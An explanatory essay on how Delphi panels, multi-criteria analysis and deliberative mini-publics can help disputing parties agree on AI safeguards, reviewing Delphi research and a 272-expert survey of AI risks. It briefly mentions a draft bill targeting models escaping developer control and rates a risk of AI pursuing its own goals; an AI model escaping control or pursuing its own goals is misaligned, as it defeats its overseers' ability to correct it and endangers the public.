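# Delphi panels, multi-criteria analysis and citizens' assemblies as ways to agree on AI safeguards

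## What do people disagree about when they disagree about AI safeguards?

Delphi panels, multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) and deliberative mini-publics are structured ways to inform decisions that divide people. In a Delphi panel, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds. MCDA scores the options on several criteria and combines the scores. In a mini-public, ordinary people chosen largely by lot deliberate on the question. All three methods are decades older than today's AI systems, but researchers, governments and companies have begun to apply them to AI safeguards, meaning measures to reduce harm from AI, such as testing a model before release or reporting incidents afterwards. Whether a method helps depends on what the people in a dispute disagree about, which is not always obvious even to them.

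Suppose a developer has just trained a powerful new model, and a government must choose a safeguard for models of this kind. It could require outside testing, in which independent evaluators examine the model before release. It could require a staged release, in which the developer gives the model to a few customers first, then to more, while monitoring how they use it and what goes wrong. Or it could require only that the developer report incidents, leaving it free to release the model when it likes. A safety group wants outside testing, the developer wants only incident reporting, and the regulator, which would have to staff and enforce the chosen safeguard, leans towards staged release.

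The example is invented, but American politicians are having much the same argument. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most capable models, centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that the AI developer Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, check the labs' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. To block a model, the department would have to show a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1bn in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also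 have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Safety advocates preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July, and said Anthropic's draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on overriding state laws.

### Facts, values and interests

A rough inequality helps to pull the dispute apart. Compare outside testing with incident reporting alone. Let *p* stand for the amount by which testing lowers the chance of some serious harm, *H* for how bad that harm would be, and *D* for the cost of the delay. Anyone who simply weighs expected gains against costs will favour testing when

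*p* × *H* > *D*

(Some people refuse to weigh catastrophes this way and would want testing however small *p* turned out to be. That is a difference in values too.)

The size of *p* is a question of fact. The safety group expects outside evaluators to catch dangerous capabilities, while the developer expects them to find little that its own staff missed. An experiment could provide evidence by giving an inside team and an outside team the same models, some with planted flaws, and counting what each finds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites studies suggesting that evaluators who see only a model's outputs detect too few of its risks. So *p* probably depends on how much access the developer grants, and experts have little consensus on that point. It is also hard to forecast real-world harm from a test result, especially for rare and severe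 events with no past cases to count. Evidence can settle this part of the dispute, but gathering it may take longer than the government has.

Even if the experiment succeeds and everyone accepts the same *p*, the safety group and the developer can still disagree, because an evaluator's hit rate does not determine how many weeks of delay a given drop in risk is worth. Delay also harms people if the model would have been useful to doctors or small firms. Older industries have had to set numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that in American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Engineers can estimate whether a plant meets those limits,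 but no measurement could have set them, and risks in the hundredfold gap between the two British figures still require judgement. Most AI developers instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra precautions. These thresholds serve as a proxy for risk but do not specify how likely or how severe a harm the company is prepared to accept.

Facts and values are not completely separate. Stix and Maas (2021) point out in *Bridging the Gap* that people in AI policy differ in how much uncertainty they tolerate and in how probable a danger must be before it justifies far-reaching action. Two people can therefore agree on every number in a study of outside testing and still disagree about whether it is enough evidence to act on.

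Interests cause disagreement because *H* and *D* fall on different people. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The respondents judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to harm from AI, but assigned most of the responsibility for preventing it to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues call this mismatch a form of moral hazard. The developer in the example loses sales and perhaps its lead over rivals if testing delays the model, while strangers would suffer most of the harm from any catastrophe. It could therefore accept that testing is worth it for society as a whole and still lobby against it. Evidence can show who loses from testing, but it doesn't give them a reason to accept the loss. Public or pooled funding of audits, which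 Ziosi and colleagues list among ways to keep evaluators independent, might give them one, because it would shift part of the cost even if nobody changed their mind about whether testing works.

The dispute over Anthropic's draft involves all these kinds of disagreement. According to Stanciuc, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI objected that, without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. This is a prediction, and experience with financial auditors is relevant to it. The thresholds of $1bn and 50 people reflect a judgement about how much harm justifies stopping a product. The clause that lets a lab pay its own evaluator, provided the fee does not depend on the result, concerns who pays and who gains influence by paying.

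It is often hard to tell which of these a dispute involves. Anthropic's draft AI bill, for example, raised a question about the company's motives that the text of the bill cannot settle. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought the draft read as though business interests had won out over safety concerns. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said it put the company's published proposals into legislative language and did not cover everything the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply and was not persuaded.

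In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, the political theorists Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) propose excluding factual claims supported only by science that partisans funded or carried out. They would apply this filter to alarmist environmental groups as well as to oil companies. The filter is awkward for AI because developers control access to their models and produce much of the evidence on them, so a strict version would exclude much of what is known about *p*.

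### What would count as agreement

"Agreement" is as ambiguous as "disagreement". The safety group, the developer and the regulator could agree in at least five senses.

| Sense of agreement | In the example | What may still divide them |
|---|---|---|
| The same belief | All expect outside testing to catch most dangerous capabilities | Whether that is worth the delay |
| The same ranking | All put outside testing first, staged release next and reporting last | Their reasons, and who should pay |
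| A compromise | All accept staged release, though only the regulator likes it best | Nearly everything; each may reopen the deal when it grows stronger |
| The same action for different reasons | All back incident reporting, the safety group as a source of evidence and the developer as a light burden | What should follow once reports come in |
| The same view of the dispute | All accept that the open question is how much delay to tolerate, and that the others' concerns are legitimate | The answer |

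A shared ranking is the hardest of these to reach in practice. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) opens with a remark by the judge Stephen Breyer on why the US Sentencing Commission fell back on past practice instead of working out punishments from principle. Breyer suggested that if you listed all crimes in order of how much punishment they deserve and asked your friends to do the same, the lists would not match.

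Sunstein's answer is the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a particular outcome and a modest explanation for it, leaving out their deeper principles. Some people want to protect endangered species out of duty to nature, others for ecological stability, and others because an obscure plant may yield a medicine, but all can support the same law. Sunstein distinguishes this from the reverse case, in which people agree on an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. Legislators have often created agencies that way, agreeing that regulation must be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving others to work out what that means.

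Stix and Maas applied the idea to AI policy, where researchers worried about present harms such as biased algorithms had become divided from those worried about catastrophes from future systems. They argued that both camps could support the same rules on military AI or on publishing research that criminals might misuse. They recommend such agreements where the underlying disagreement looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent, but they acknowledge the weaknesses. An agreement can break without warning when a question comes up that its members never discussed. It can also cut short a conversation that would have led both camps to a better policy. And it can become too vague to commit anybody to anything, as when members agree that developers should ensure responsible development rather than agreeing on a certification scheme with named safety tests. The risk of vagueness is still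 present. White reported in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that policymakers and developers at a Washington summit in September 2026 agreed that discussions must focus on model transparency and safety, but remained divided over how to address safety concerns without halting innovation.

Agreeing on what a dispute is about is less demanding than agreeing on a ranking, and it can still be useful. Dryzek and Niemeyer call this meta-consensus, and their later paper *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek 2007) presents it as an ideal outcome of deliberation. It has three parts, which concern values, beliefs and preferences. People accept each other's values as legitimate, without agreeing which should come first. They accept each other's disputed beliefs as credible. And they agree on which options are acceptable and what distinguishes them.

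The main case is a dispute over the Bloomfield Track, a road through World Heritage rainforest in northern Australia. One group put the local community's needs first and wanted the road open because they thought it served those needs. Another put the environment first and wanted the road closed because they thought it harmed the forest. A third also put the environment first but wanted the road open, because they believed tourism would raise concern for the forest. The two environmentalist groups shared a priority but disagreed about whether the road helped or harmed the forest. The two groups in favour of the road wanted the same outcome for different reasons, which is known as an incompletely theorised agreement.

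Dryzek and Niemeyer describe a citizens' jury of twelve that considered the road's future. At the start, none of the five options, which ranged from sealing the road to closing it, was the first choice of more than four jurors. By the end, seven wanted closure. The jurors had come to doubt that the road did much for the community, and to take more seriously the claim that any open road would bring further development into the forest. They still disagreed about what to do, but they now saw the choice as one between closure and all the other options. This was one small jury on a local issue, with no deep clash of identities. There was such a clash in a Colorado dialogue on HIV policy, where 60 to 70 participants, including gay activists and fundamentalist Christians, met for months with a mediator. Neither side changed its values, but they agreed in writing that prevention had to suit communities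 with a range of moral perspectives. They then agreed on a package that included moral education in schools and sexually explicit material for gay men, each of which one side still found objectionable.

A shared view of what a dispute is about can be a poor one. Before Australia's referendum on becoming a republic, voters were already divided along a common dimension, elitist against non-elitist, which Dryzek and Niemeyer suspect campaigners had created. After a deliberative poll, the dominant dimension was republic against monarchy, the actual subject of the referendum.

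### Three methods and two rivals

A Delphi panel is a group of experts who answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. It produces estimates or ratings, records the reasons for them, and shows how much the experts still disagree. It suits disputes about facts, such as how much outside testing would reduce risk. Saeri and colleagues, who used three rounds for their survey, explain that repeated rounds let experts who differ only because they misread a definition correct themselves, so any remaining disagreement is more likely to be real.

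Multi-criteria decision analysis brings together a decision-maker, an analyst and often stakeholders, meaning the people or organisations that bear a safeguard's risks or costs or have to carry it out. They score each option on criteria such as risk reduction and delay, and give each criterion a weight. The result is a ranking of the options and a test of whether that ranking holds when the weights change. The method addresses differences in values because each party has to state how much of one thing it would give up for another. Ziosi and colleagues say its suitability for decisions about the most advanced AI remains largely untested.

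A deliberative mini-public consists of ordinary people, chosen largely by lot, who learn about an issue and discuss it before giving a considered view. In a citizens' assembly, they meet over several days and write recommendations together. In a deliberative poll, the organisers survey them before and after the discussion, and they don't have to agree on a text. Of the three methods, the mini-public does the most to address conflicting interests, because its members are not there to defend a company's revenue or an agency's budget. It also shows how much a cross-section of the public values safety and speed, but it cannot make the developer accept the cost of safeguards.

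All this takes time and money, so the methods have to improve on what would otherwise happen, which is mostly bargaining and voting. Bargaining deals directly with interests. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give AI firms a duty of care, let Washington block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The draft looks like a trade between people who want tougher federal control and people who want a single set of rules. A bargain like this can become law, which a panel's report cannot do by itself. But the terms depend on who has leverage, and the parties can agree to it without finding out whether outside testing works.

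Majority voting is quick and familiar, but with three or more options, every option can lose to another. On a committee of three, with one member siding with each party, the safety group's ally might rank outside testing first, then staged release, then reporting. The regulator's ally ranks staged release first, then reporting, then testing. The developer's ally ranks reporting first, but prefers a single test to open-ended monitoring and so puts staged release last. Testing then beats staged release by two votes to one, staged release beats reporting by two to one, and reporting beats testing by two to one. If the committee votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of votes chooses the safeguard.

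The problem disappears if all three members see the options as a line from light to strict and prefer options closer to their favourite. The developer's ally would then put staged release second, and staged release would beat both alternatives. Agreeing on how the options differ is therefore useful even to people who plan to settle the matter by a vote.

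## How does a Delphi panel work, and does it improve judgement?

The Delphi method came out of planning for nuclear war. In the early 1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank working for the US Air Force, wanted to estimate which American industries a Soviet planner would bomb, and how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount. Linstone and Turoff (1975) recount in *The Delphi Method* that the alternative to asking experts was a long and costly search for data to feed into models almost too big for the computers of the day, and that guesses about Soviet policy would still have driven the results.

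Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of RAND gave a group of experts a series of questionnaires, with feedback on the group's opinions between them. They described the exercise in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963) and gave its purpose as obtaining the most reliable consensus of a group of experts. A RAND forecasting study from 1964, on subjects from automation to population control, introduced the method to people outside defence. By 1974, Linstone and Turoff thought the number of Delphi studies might have reached a thousand.

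### The procedure, round by round

Suppose the regulator in the earlier example wants to estimate *p*, the amount by which outside testing would lower the chance of serious harm. The organisers first have to choose a panel, with little research to guide them. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) lists recommended sizes from five to sixty panellists, with hardly any evidence behind them. Real panels range from fewer than ten people to more than a hundred. For outside testing, a sensible panel might include independent evaluators, developers' own testers and people who have investigated AI incidents.

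The organisers then send out the first questionnaire. They can write every question themselves, but letting panellists add some lowers the risk of missing something. Each panellist answers alone, and the organisers don't tell the others who gave which answer.

The organisers then send everyone the median answer and the range covered by the middle half of the answers. For example, the median estimate might be that outside testing would remove 20% of the risk, with a quarter of the panel at 10% or below and a quarter at 40% or above. In the version set out in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967), the organisers also invite anyone outside that range to defend their figure or reconsider it. A panellist who answered 60% might explain that evaluators with deep access to a model had found flaws its developer had missed. The organisers edit the reasons and pass them on without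 names, and everyone answers again.

Helmer's version used four questionnaires, but many organisers continue until the answers have mostly stopped changing. This can happen without agreement, for example when some panellists settle on 10% and others on 50%. The group's answer is usually the median or mean of the final round, with every panellist counting equally.

The procedure is meant to avoid three problems with meetings, which Dalkey (1969) describes in a RAND report also called *The Delphi Method*. The person who talks most sways the group, although how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. Much of the conversation serves the interests of individuals or of the group rather than helping to solve the problem at hand. People also give in to pressure to conform, as the psychologist Solomon Asch showed by placing volunteers among actors who all gave an obviously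 wrong answer.

Dalkey matched each problem with a remedy. Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant individuals, because a junior evaluator can contradict the head of a large AI lab without either knowing it. Controlled feedback cuts out irrelevant talk. A statistical summary reduces the pressure to conform, because nobody has to agree on a common answer and every opinion counts towards the final figure. Dalkey also liked that anonymity lets panellists share responsibility and speak freely. But it also means that nobody has to answer for a careless estimate. The organisers also gain a good deal of influence, since they word the questions and edit the panellists' reasons.

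### Panels that look for disagreement

Murray Turoff, who had worked on emergency planning in the Executive Office of the President, developed a variant of the conventional Delphi, which tries to bring experts' views together. His variant, the policy Delphi, tries to draw out the strongest possible opposing views on an issue, according to an overview called *The Delphi Technique*.

A Delphi that seeks consensus and a policy Delphi can look alike to a panellist. Linstone and Turoff describe four phases that a Delphi usually goes through. First, the panellists contribute whatever they think is relevant. Second, the organisers work out where the panellists agree and what they mean by words such as "important", "desirable" and "feasible". Third, if there is serious disagreement, the panel explores the reasons for it. Fourth, everyone makes a final evaluation. An organiser who wants consensus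 hopes the third phase will be short, but in a policy Delphi that phase produces most of what the commissioning body wants.

A policy Delphi on outside testing might ask panellists to rate desirability and feasibility separately. The safety group and the regulator might both find testing desirable, but the regulator might doubt that there are enough qualified evaluators. The developer might think testing is feasible but object to the delay. A single rating of "support for outside testing" would give the regulator and the developer the same score, even though extra money for training evaluators would win over only the regulator. A policy Delphi also needs a different panel, with people who hold each serious position, including those who would be passed over in a search for the best-informed experts.

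Linstone and Turoff warn that organisers who ignore disagreement can create an artificial consensus, because discouraged dissenters drop out. The remaining answers then look more uniform even if nobody has changed their mind.

### How the consensus rule makes the result

A panel that aims for consensus needs a rule for recognising it. Suppose twenty panellists rate outside testing from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support). Nine give it 5, eight give it 4, one gives it 3 and two give it 2.

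One type of rule requires a minimum share of panellists to support an item. *Towards enhanced telephone triage for chest pain*, a Delphi study on which life-threatening conditions telephone staff must identify, listed a condition if more than 70% of the panel rated it 4 or 5. The twenty panellists' ratings meet this rule, since 17 of them (85%) chose 4 or 5. They would also meet a stricter rule that defines "high consensus" as more than 80%.

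Another type of rule is based on how closely the answers cluster. It might require at least 90% of the panel to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it. The median here is 4. Eighteen panellists (90%) are within one point of it, but only eight (40%) are exactly on it, so there is no consensus by this rule.

Small changes to the panel show how differently the two rules behave:

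| Panel | Gave 4 or 5 | Median | Within one point of median | On the median | Over 80% support? | Clustered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 85% | 4 | 90% | 40% | Yes | No |
| Two panellists move from 4 to 5 | 85% | 5 | 85% | 55% | Yes | No |
| Five panellists move from 5 to 4 | 85% | 4 | 90% | 65% | Yes | Yes |
| The two who gave 2 drop out | 94% | 4.5 | 94% | 0% | Yes | No |

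The panel meets the clustering rule for consensus when five panellists lower their ratings, but fails both parts of it when two raise theirs, because the median jumps to 5 and the panellist who gave a 3 is then too far below it. In the last row, the median falls between two points on the scale, so no panellist's rating can match it. The support rule has its own weakness, since the score rises if the two dissenters leave the panel.

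Both rules are defensible. A regulator deciding whether to require testing probably cares most about support, while one that wants a single estimate of *p* should care about clustering. Organisers should publish their rule before the first round, because choosing it after seeing the answers would let them choose the result. Neither rule reflects who the dissenters are. If the two panellists who gave a 2 are the only ones who would have to carry out the tests, 85% support is less reassuring.

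### Does revision make estimates more accurate?

Much of a Delphi panel's accuracy comes from pooling answers, before anyone revises them. If the true value is above the panel's median, everyone at or below the median is at least as far from the truth as the median is, and that is at least half the panel. The same holds in reverse if the true value is below the median. So the median does at least as well as half the panel on any question. The case for Delphi is that feedback and revision improve on this initial median.

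Dalkey tested the idea in 1968, mostly on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. He asked them questions they couldn't answer from memory but could make a sensible guess at, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students then saw the group's median and quartiles and answered again. The group's second median was more accurate than its first on 89 of the 220 questions, less accurate on 51 and equally accurate on 80. Groups that answered a second time without feedback did not improve. In a small comparison with face-to-face discussion, the questionnaires produced the better answer on 13 of 20 questions, which could easily be chance.

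Dalkey's explanation is that the students who kept their first answers tended to have been more accurate than those who changed them. Suppose the true answer is 100, three panellists say 110 and stick to it, and two say 200. The mean is 146. If the two outliers see this and lower their answers to 160, the mean falls to 130, which is closer to the true answer even though nobody has learned anything about the subject.

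Now suppose the three who refuse to move say 200 and the two who are willing to reconsider say 110. The mean starts at 164. If the two move up to 140, the panel converges as before, but the mean rises to 176, further from the truth. This mechanism helps only when the people who hold firm know more than the people who give way.

Among students whose answers were equally far from the median, those further from the truth tended to change their answers more, so the second round seems to have brought out some knowledge that the first had missed. But Dalkey found that answers were drawn much more strongly towards the median than towards the truth, and they converged more than the gain in accuracy justified. A narrow spread in the final round is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than the same spread in the first.

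The student groups tended to give more accurate answers to questions on which their average self-rated competence was high. But the students who rated themselves most competent did no better than the whole group. An organiser could therefore use self-ratings to flag the estimates that deserve least trust, but not to decide which panellists to listen to.

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed the experiments that researchers had carried out by the end of the century:

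| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple average of separate judgements | 12 studies | 2 studies | 2 studies |
| Ordinary group discussion | 5 studies | 1 study | 2 studies |

Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage for Delphi over other structured ways of running a group. Most of the benefit may come from having some structure rather than from Delphi's particular features.

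Delphi's record is good, but a count of wins doesn't measure the size of the wins or the quality of the studies. Rowe and Wright also point out that laboratory versions differ from the original idea, for example in how expert the panellists are and what feedback they get. They suspect that a Delphi run to the ideal specification would do better.

Testing that suspicion properly would take a large experiment. Bolger and colleagues calculate that comparing panels of five with panels of nine would need sixty panels of each size, or 840 people, to detect a moderate effect. The two earlier experiments on panel size used a handful of groups each and found no consistent pattern.

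### What changes panellists' minds

Dalkey found that adding panellists' reasons to the feedback did not make answers more accurate, even though a panellist might be expected to learn more from an argument than from a median. One group of students wrote down reasons whenever their answers fell outside the middle half, and the group then received a summary of those reasons. A second group saw only the statistics.

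Giving panellists new facts worked better. In *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) added one relevant fact to the usual feedback of median and quartiles. Accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount, and more people revised their answers. Telling each panellist where they stood in the group's distribution brought no improvement over the usual feedback. The students who exchanged reasons were drawing on the same general knowledge, so perhaps they had little to teach each other. Experts who have worked on different AI systems might have more to teach each other. Even so, organisers of a panel on outside testing would do well to circulate test results between rounds.

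Meijering and Tobi (2016), in *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, ran an experiment inside a real Delphi with expert panellists. Some experts received reasons and summary statistics as feedback, and others received only reasons. Both groups changed their opinions to the same degree. But in one of the questionnaire's two sections, agreement changed differently in the two groups, mainly because it fell among the experts who saw only reasons. More experts dropped out of the group that also saw the statistics.

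This result weakens the case for treating convergence as a sign of learning. If good arguments were bringing the experts together, the arguments alone should have done it. The experiment had no right answers to check against, so it can't show which group ended up nearer the truth. But it does suggest that an organiser can affect how much a panel agrees by deciding whether to show the numbers.

Bolger and colleagues studied whether people who change their minds do so for the better. They asked 252 people recruited online to make ten yes-or-no forecasts, including whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country's territory. Each person then saw six to eighteen answers, with reasons, that the researchers had collected earlier from other people. Two-thirds of those answers always disagreed with the person's own.

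People seldom changed their answers, revising only slightly more than one in ten even in the conditions that produced the most revision. About as many changes went from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and on one question changes for the worse clearly outnumbered changes for the better. Larger groups and a wider range of arguments did not make the changes any better. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking revised more often, but their forecasts did not improve more.

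The experiment was harder on its participants than a real panel would be. On eight of the ten questions, most people were right at the start, so honest feedback would have shown only the mistaken minority that most others disagreed with them. In the experiment, the people who were right also faced a majority against them. More people started out right than wrong, and equal numbers changed in each direction, so those who were wrong gave way somewhat more readily, which is at least a faint pull towards the truth. Yes-or-no questions also leave no room for small adjustments, and Bolger and colleagues note that panellists in real Delphi studies tend to revise much more. The finding is still a reason not to treat revision as improvement, because people who read persuasive reasons for a wrong answer may well adopt it.

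### Sackman's attack and the replies

RAND itself published the best-known attack on the method. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) judged about 150 studies by the standards that the American Psychological Association and other professional bodies had set for tests and questionnaires. He concluded that companies and governments should stop using conventional Delphi until it had been scientifically established.

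Sackman also complained that he found no study listing the training and experience that qualified each panellist, and he doubted that expertise mattered much anyway. His evidence included eight sets of expert forecasts of American national output between 1953 and 1963, which were wrong by an average of $10bn. Assuming that output would grow by as much as it had the year before gave an average error of $12bn. Sackman treated the two results as equivalent, although the experts' average error was about a sixth smaller.

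He also objected that organisers presented pooled opinion as prediction and seldom checked later whether it was right. A panel's estimate of when a technology will arrive records what a few people believed that year, and their belief may have no connection with what later happens.

Sackman's most damaging criticism was that Delphi panellists do not answer independently. Ten experts who separately arrive at the same figure provide ten pieces of evidence, even if not perfectly independent ones. Once they have seen one another's answers, their agreement is weaker evidence, and the usual statistical tests no longer apply. Sackman called the outcome "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus".

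Helmer dismissed the report as a vituperative attack built on misconceptions, and in 1975 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an issue to responses. Linstone and Turoff answered several contemporary criticisms of Delphi. They said that any committee has the problem of choosing good members, and that any study depends on the honesty of the people who run it. They thought a Delphi summary was more likely than an ordinary group report to expose misrepresentation. They also accused some critics of judging all Delphi designs by one that had failed in one setting.

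These replies have some force, because Sackman never compared Delphi with the alternatives. He acknowledged this, and said he was suggesting, without proof, that most Delphi results were unreliable. A regulator who gives up on Delphi will probably go back to committee meetings, and Rowe and Wright's later count favours Delphi over those. But the problems with committees don't make the answers in Delphi's later rounds independent. Organisers can easily address much of that objection by publishing the full spread of first-round answers next to the final ones, so that readers can see how much agreement existed before anyone knew what the others thought.

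### Questions without a right answer

The accuracy experiments all used questions whose answers could be checked, either in a reference book or later in the news. The size of *p* is a similar kind of question, but no later event can show that a panel was wrong about how much delay *p* justifies.

This undermines the explanation of why Delphi works. Dalkey's students improved largely because those who held firm were nearer the truth and drew the average towards them. On a question of value, holding firm may only mean that a panellist is stubborn or has a lot of money at stake. If the developer's representatives never change their answers and everyone else compromises, the average moves towards the developer's position.

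Dalkey proposed a way to test whether a group that rates the importance of several goals is estimating something real, even if nobody can look it up. If it is, the ratings should not be scattered at random, they should converge after feedback, and two similar groups should reach similar results. These conditions are reasonable, but conformity would also produce convergence, and two panels of people with similar careers may agree because they share the same blind spots. Dalkey also mentioned evidence that people stating their personal values converge very little, so when a panel does converge on such questions, the convergence needs some explanation.

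A panellist might raise her rating of outside testing from 2 to 4 because she learned from the feedback that testing takes two weeks, not the two months she had assumed. She would then have corrected a belief without changing her values. Or she might have seen that the median was 4 and not wanted to be the odd one out, a possibility that other researchers have examined by giving panels falsified feedback. The organisers can't tell these cases apart unless they ask her why she changed her rating. They could avoid much of the confusion by asking separately how much risk testing would remove, how long it would take, and how long a delay she would accept. A median is a sensible summary of the first two answers, but for the third, a regulator learns more from how far apart the panellists are and what each is trying to protect.

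## What have Delphi panels on AI agreed on, and what have they left open?

Delphi panellists have agreed a good deal about who is exposed to AI risks and who should reduce them, but much less about how to do it. Saeri and colleagues' study had a large panel of 272 experts and published many of their comments, so readers can see where the agreement ends.

### What the 272 experts estimated

The panellists came from 37 countries. Each had at least two years' experience in a relevant job or had made three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. They answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of them (79%) completed all three rounds. Between rounds, they saw histograms of everyone's ratings, the other panellists' comments without names, and summaries of those comments. AI wrote at least some of the summaries. The survey form carried over each panellist's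 earlier answers unless they changed them.

The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 people rated lack of transparency in AI systems but only 34 rated environmental harm. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100bn in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

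The panel estimated the chance of catastrophe from each of 24 AI risks under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce them. According to MIT's project website, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the risks under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

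| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | about 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics between developers or states | about 17% | 7% |

The other two risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

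These figures can't be added together, because the risks overlap and nobody asked the panel how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would happen. The definition of a catastrophe also covers very different events, so a wave of AI-assisted fraud that cost the world $100bn would count even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10bn, but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. The change left a gap in the scale, with no level for a loss of $50bn.

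The averages also hide disagreement. Suppose eight of ten panellists put the chance of some catastrophe at 2% and the other two put it at 52%. The mean is 12%, a figure that none of them believes. The real answers were probably less lopsided, but Saeri and colleagues report that the panellists diverged sharply on how likely catastrophic outcomes were. Their estimates of expected harm were closer together, at around "substantial" for most risks, which on this scale means up to 99 deaths or $100m in losses. The researchers applied no consensus rule to these estimates, so an average of 12% does not mean that the 272 experts agreed on that figure.

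### Agreement on who is exposed and who is responsible

Panellists rated vulnerability and responsibility on a scale from 1 to 5. AI users and people affected by AI decisions received a median vulnerability of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, while companies that supply computing power and data mostly received a 2. Developers of general-purpose models scored 4 or 5 on responsibility for nearly every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies for most risks, while the people affected scored only 2 or 3.

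Most of the high ratings for developers and for the people exposed met the study's consensus rule, the same clustering rule as in the earlier example, with thresholds of 90% and 60%. (The supplement gives the second threshold as 50%.) Agreement was much rarer in the middle of the scale. The panel reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median vulnerability was 5, but in only 14% where it was 3.

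Some of that contrast may come from the rule. Because 5 is the highest rating, a median of 5 means at least half the panel chose it, which is already close to the required 60%. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee that half the panel chose 3. The 90% requirement, however, is harder to meet when the median is 5, because only ratings of 4 and 5 are within a point of 5, while 2, 3 and 4 are all within a point of 3. Working out how much of the contrast reflects real agreement would require the full set of ratings.

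When all the panellists chose the three risks that worried them most, no single risk was chosen by a majority. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of panellists), followed by power centralisation (23.5%).

Saeri and colleagues distinguish disagreement about vulnerability, which is largely factual, from disagreement about responsibility, which is largely about values. Better evidence could in principle show who is exposed to what. But more data won't settle whether, for example, a company that supplied computing power should answer for harm caused by many interacting AI systems. That depends on how much weight a distant cause should get compared with an immediate one, and where in the supply chain the law should place liability.

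The panellists' comments suggest that questions of responsibility are hard to separate from questions of fact in practice. One panellist, writing about discrimination, compared general-purpose AI to a knife. They argued that if the law blames manufacturers for stabbings, manufacturers will end up making blunt knives, so users should bear more of the responsibility. Another wanted to hold the big computing platforms responsible, on the grounds that many developers switch on a platform's bias-detection tool and trust it. The first argument depends partly on whether a developer can make a general-purpose model less biased without making it less useful, and the second on how many developers do rely on the platform's tool. Evidence on these points might change either panellist's mind, though it could not settle who is responsible on its own.

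Saeri and colleagues also combined obligation, capability and causal influence in a single responsibility rating, and they acknowledge that they did not separate who could act from who should. A panellist might give the developer a 5 because its model causes the harm, or because only its engineers know how to prevent it. The difference matters to the regulator in the earlier example. If developers are responsible mainly because they have the skills, the regulator could require them to cooperate with outside testing and still use public money to pay for it. If they are responsible because they cause the risk, there is a stronger case for making them pay for the testing.

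### The missing question about safeguards

Saeri and colleagues did not ask the panel which safeguards work, what they cost or which ones to adopt. They list this as a limitation and note that decision-makers may prefer to tackle a moderate risk that is easy to fix over a severe one that nobody knows how to reduce.

In the pragmatic-mitigations scenario, the estimated chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21% to 12%. This nine-point drop is not an estimate of *p*, the amount by which a safeguard lowers the chance of serious harm, because the survey did not specify a safeguard. One panellist could have imagined compulsory outside testing of every powerful model, and another a voluntary scheme for reporting incidents. Both could have answered 12% while disagreeing about most of what a regulator needs to know, such as which safeguard to adopt and whether to make it compulsory.

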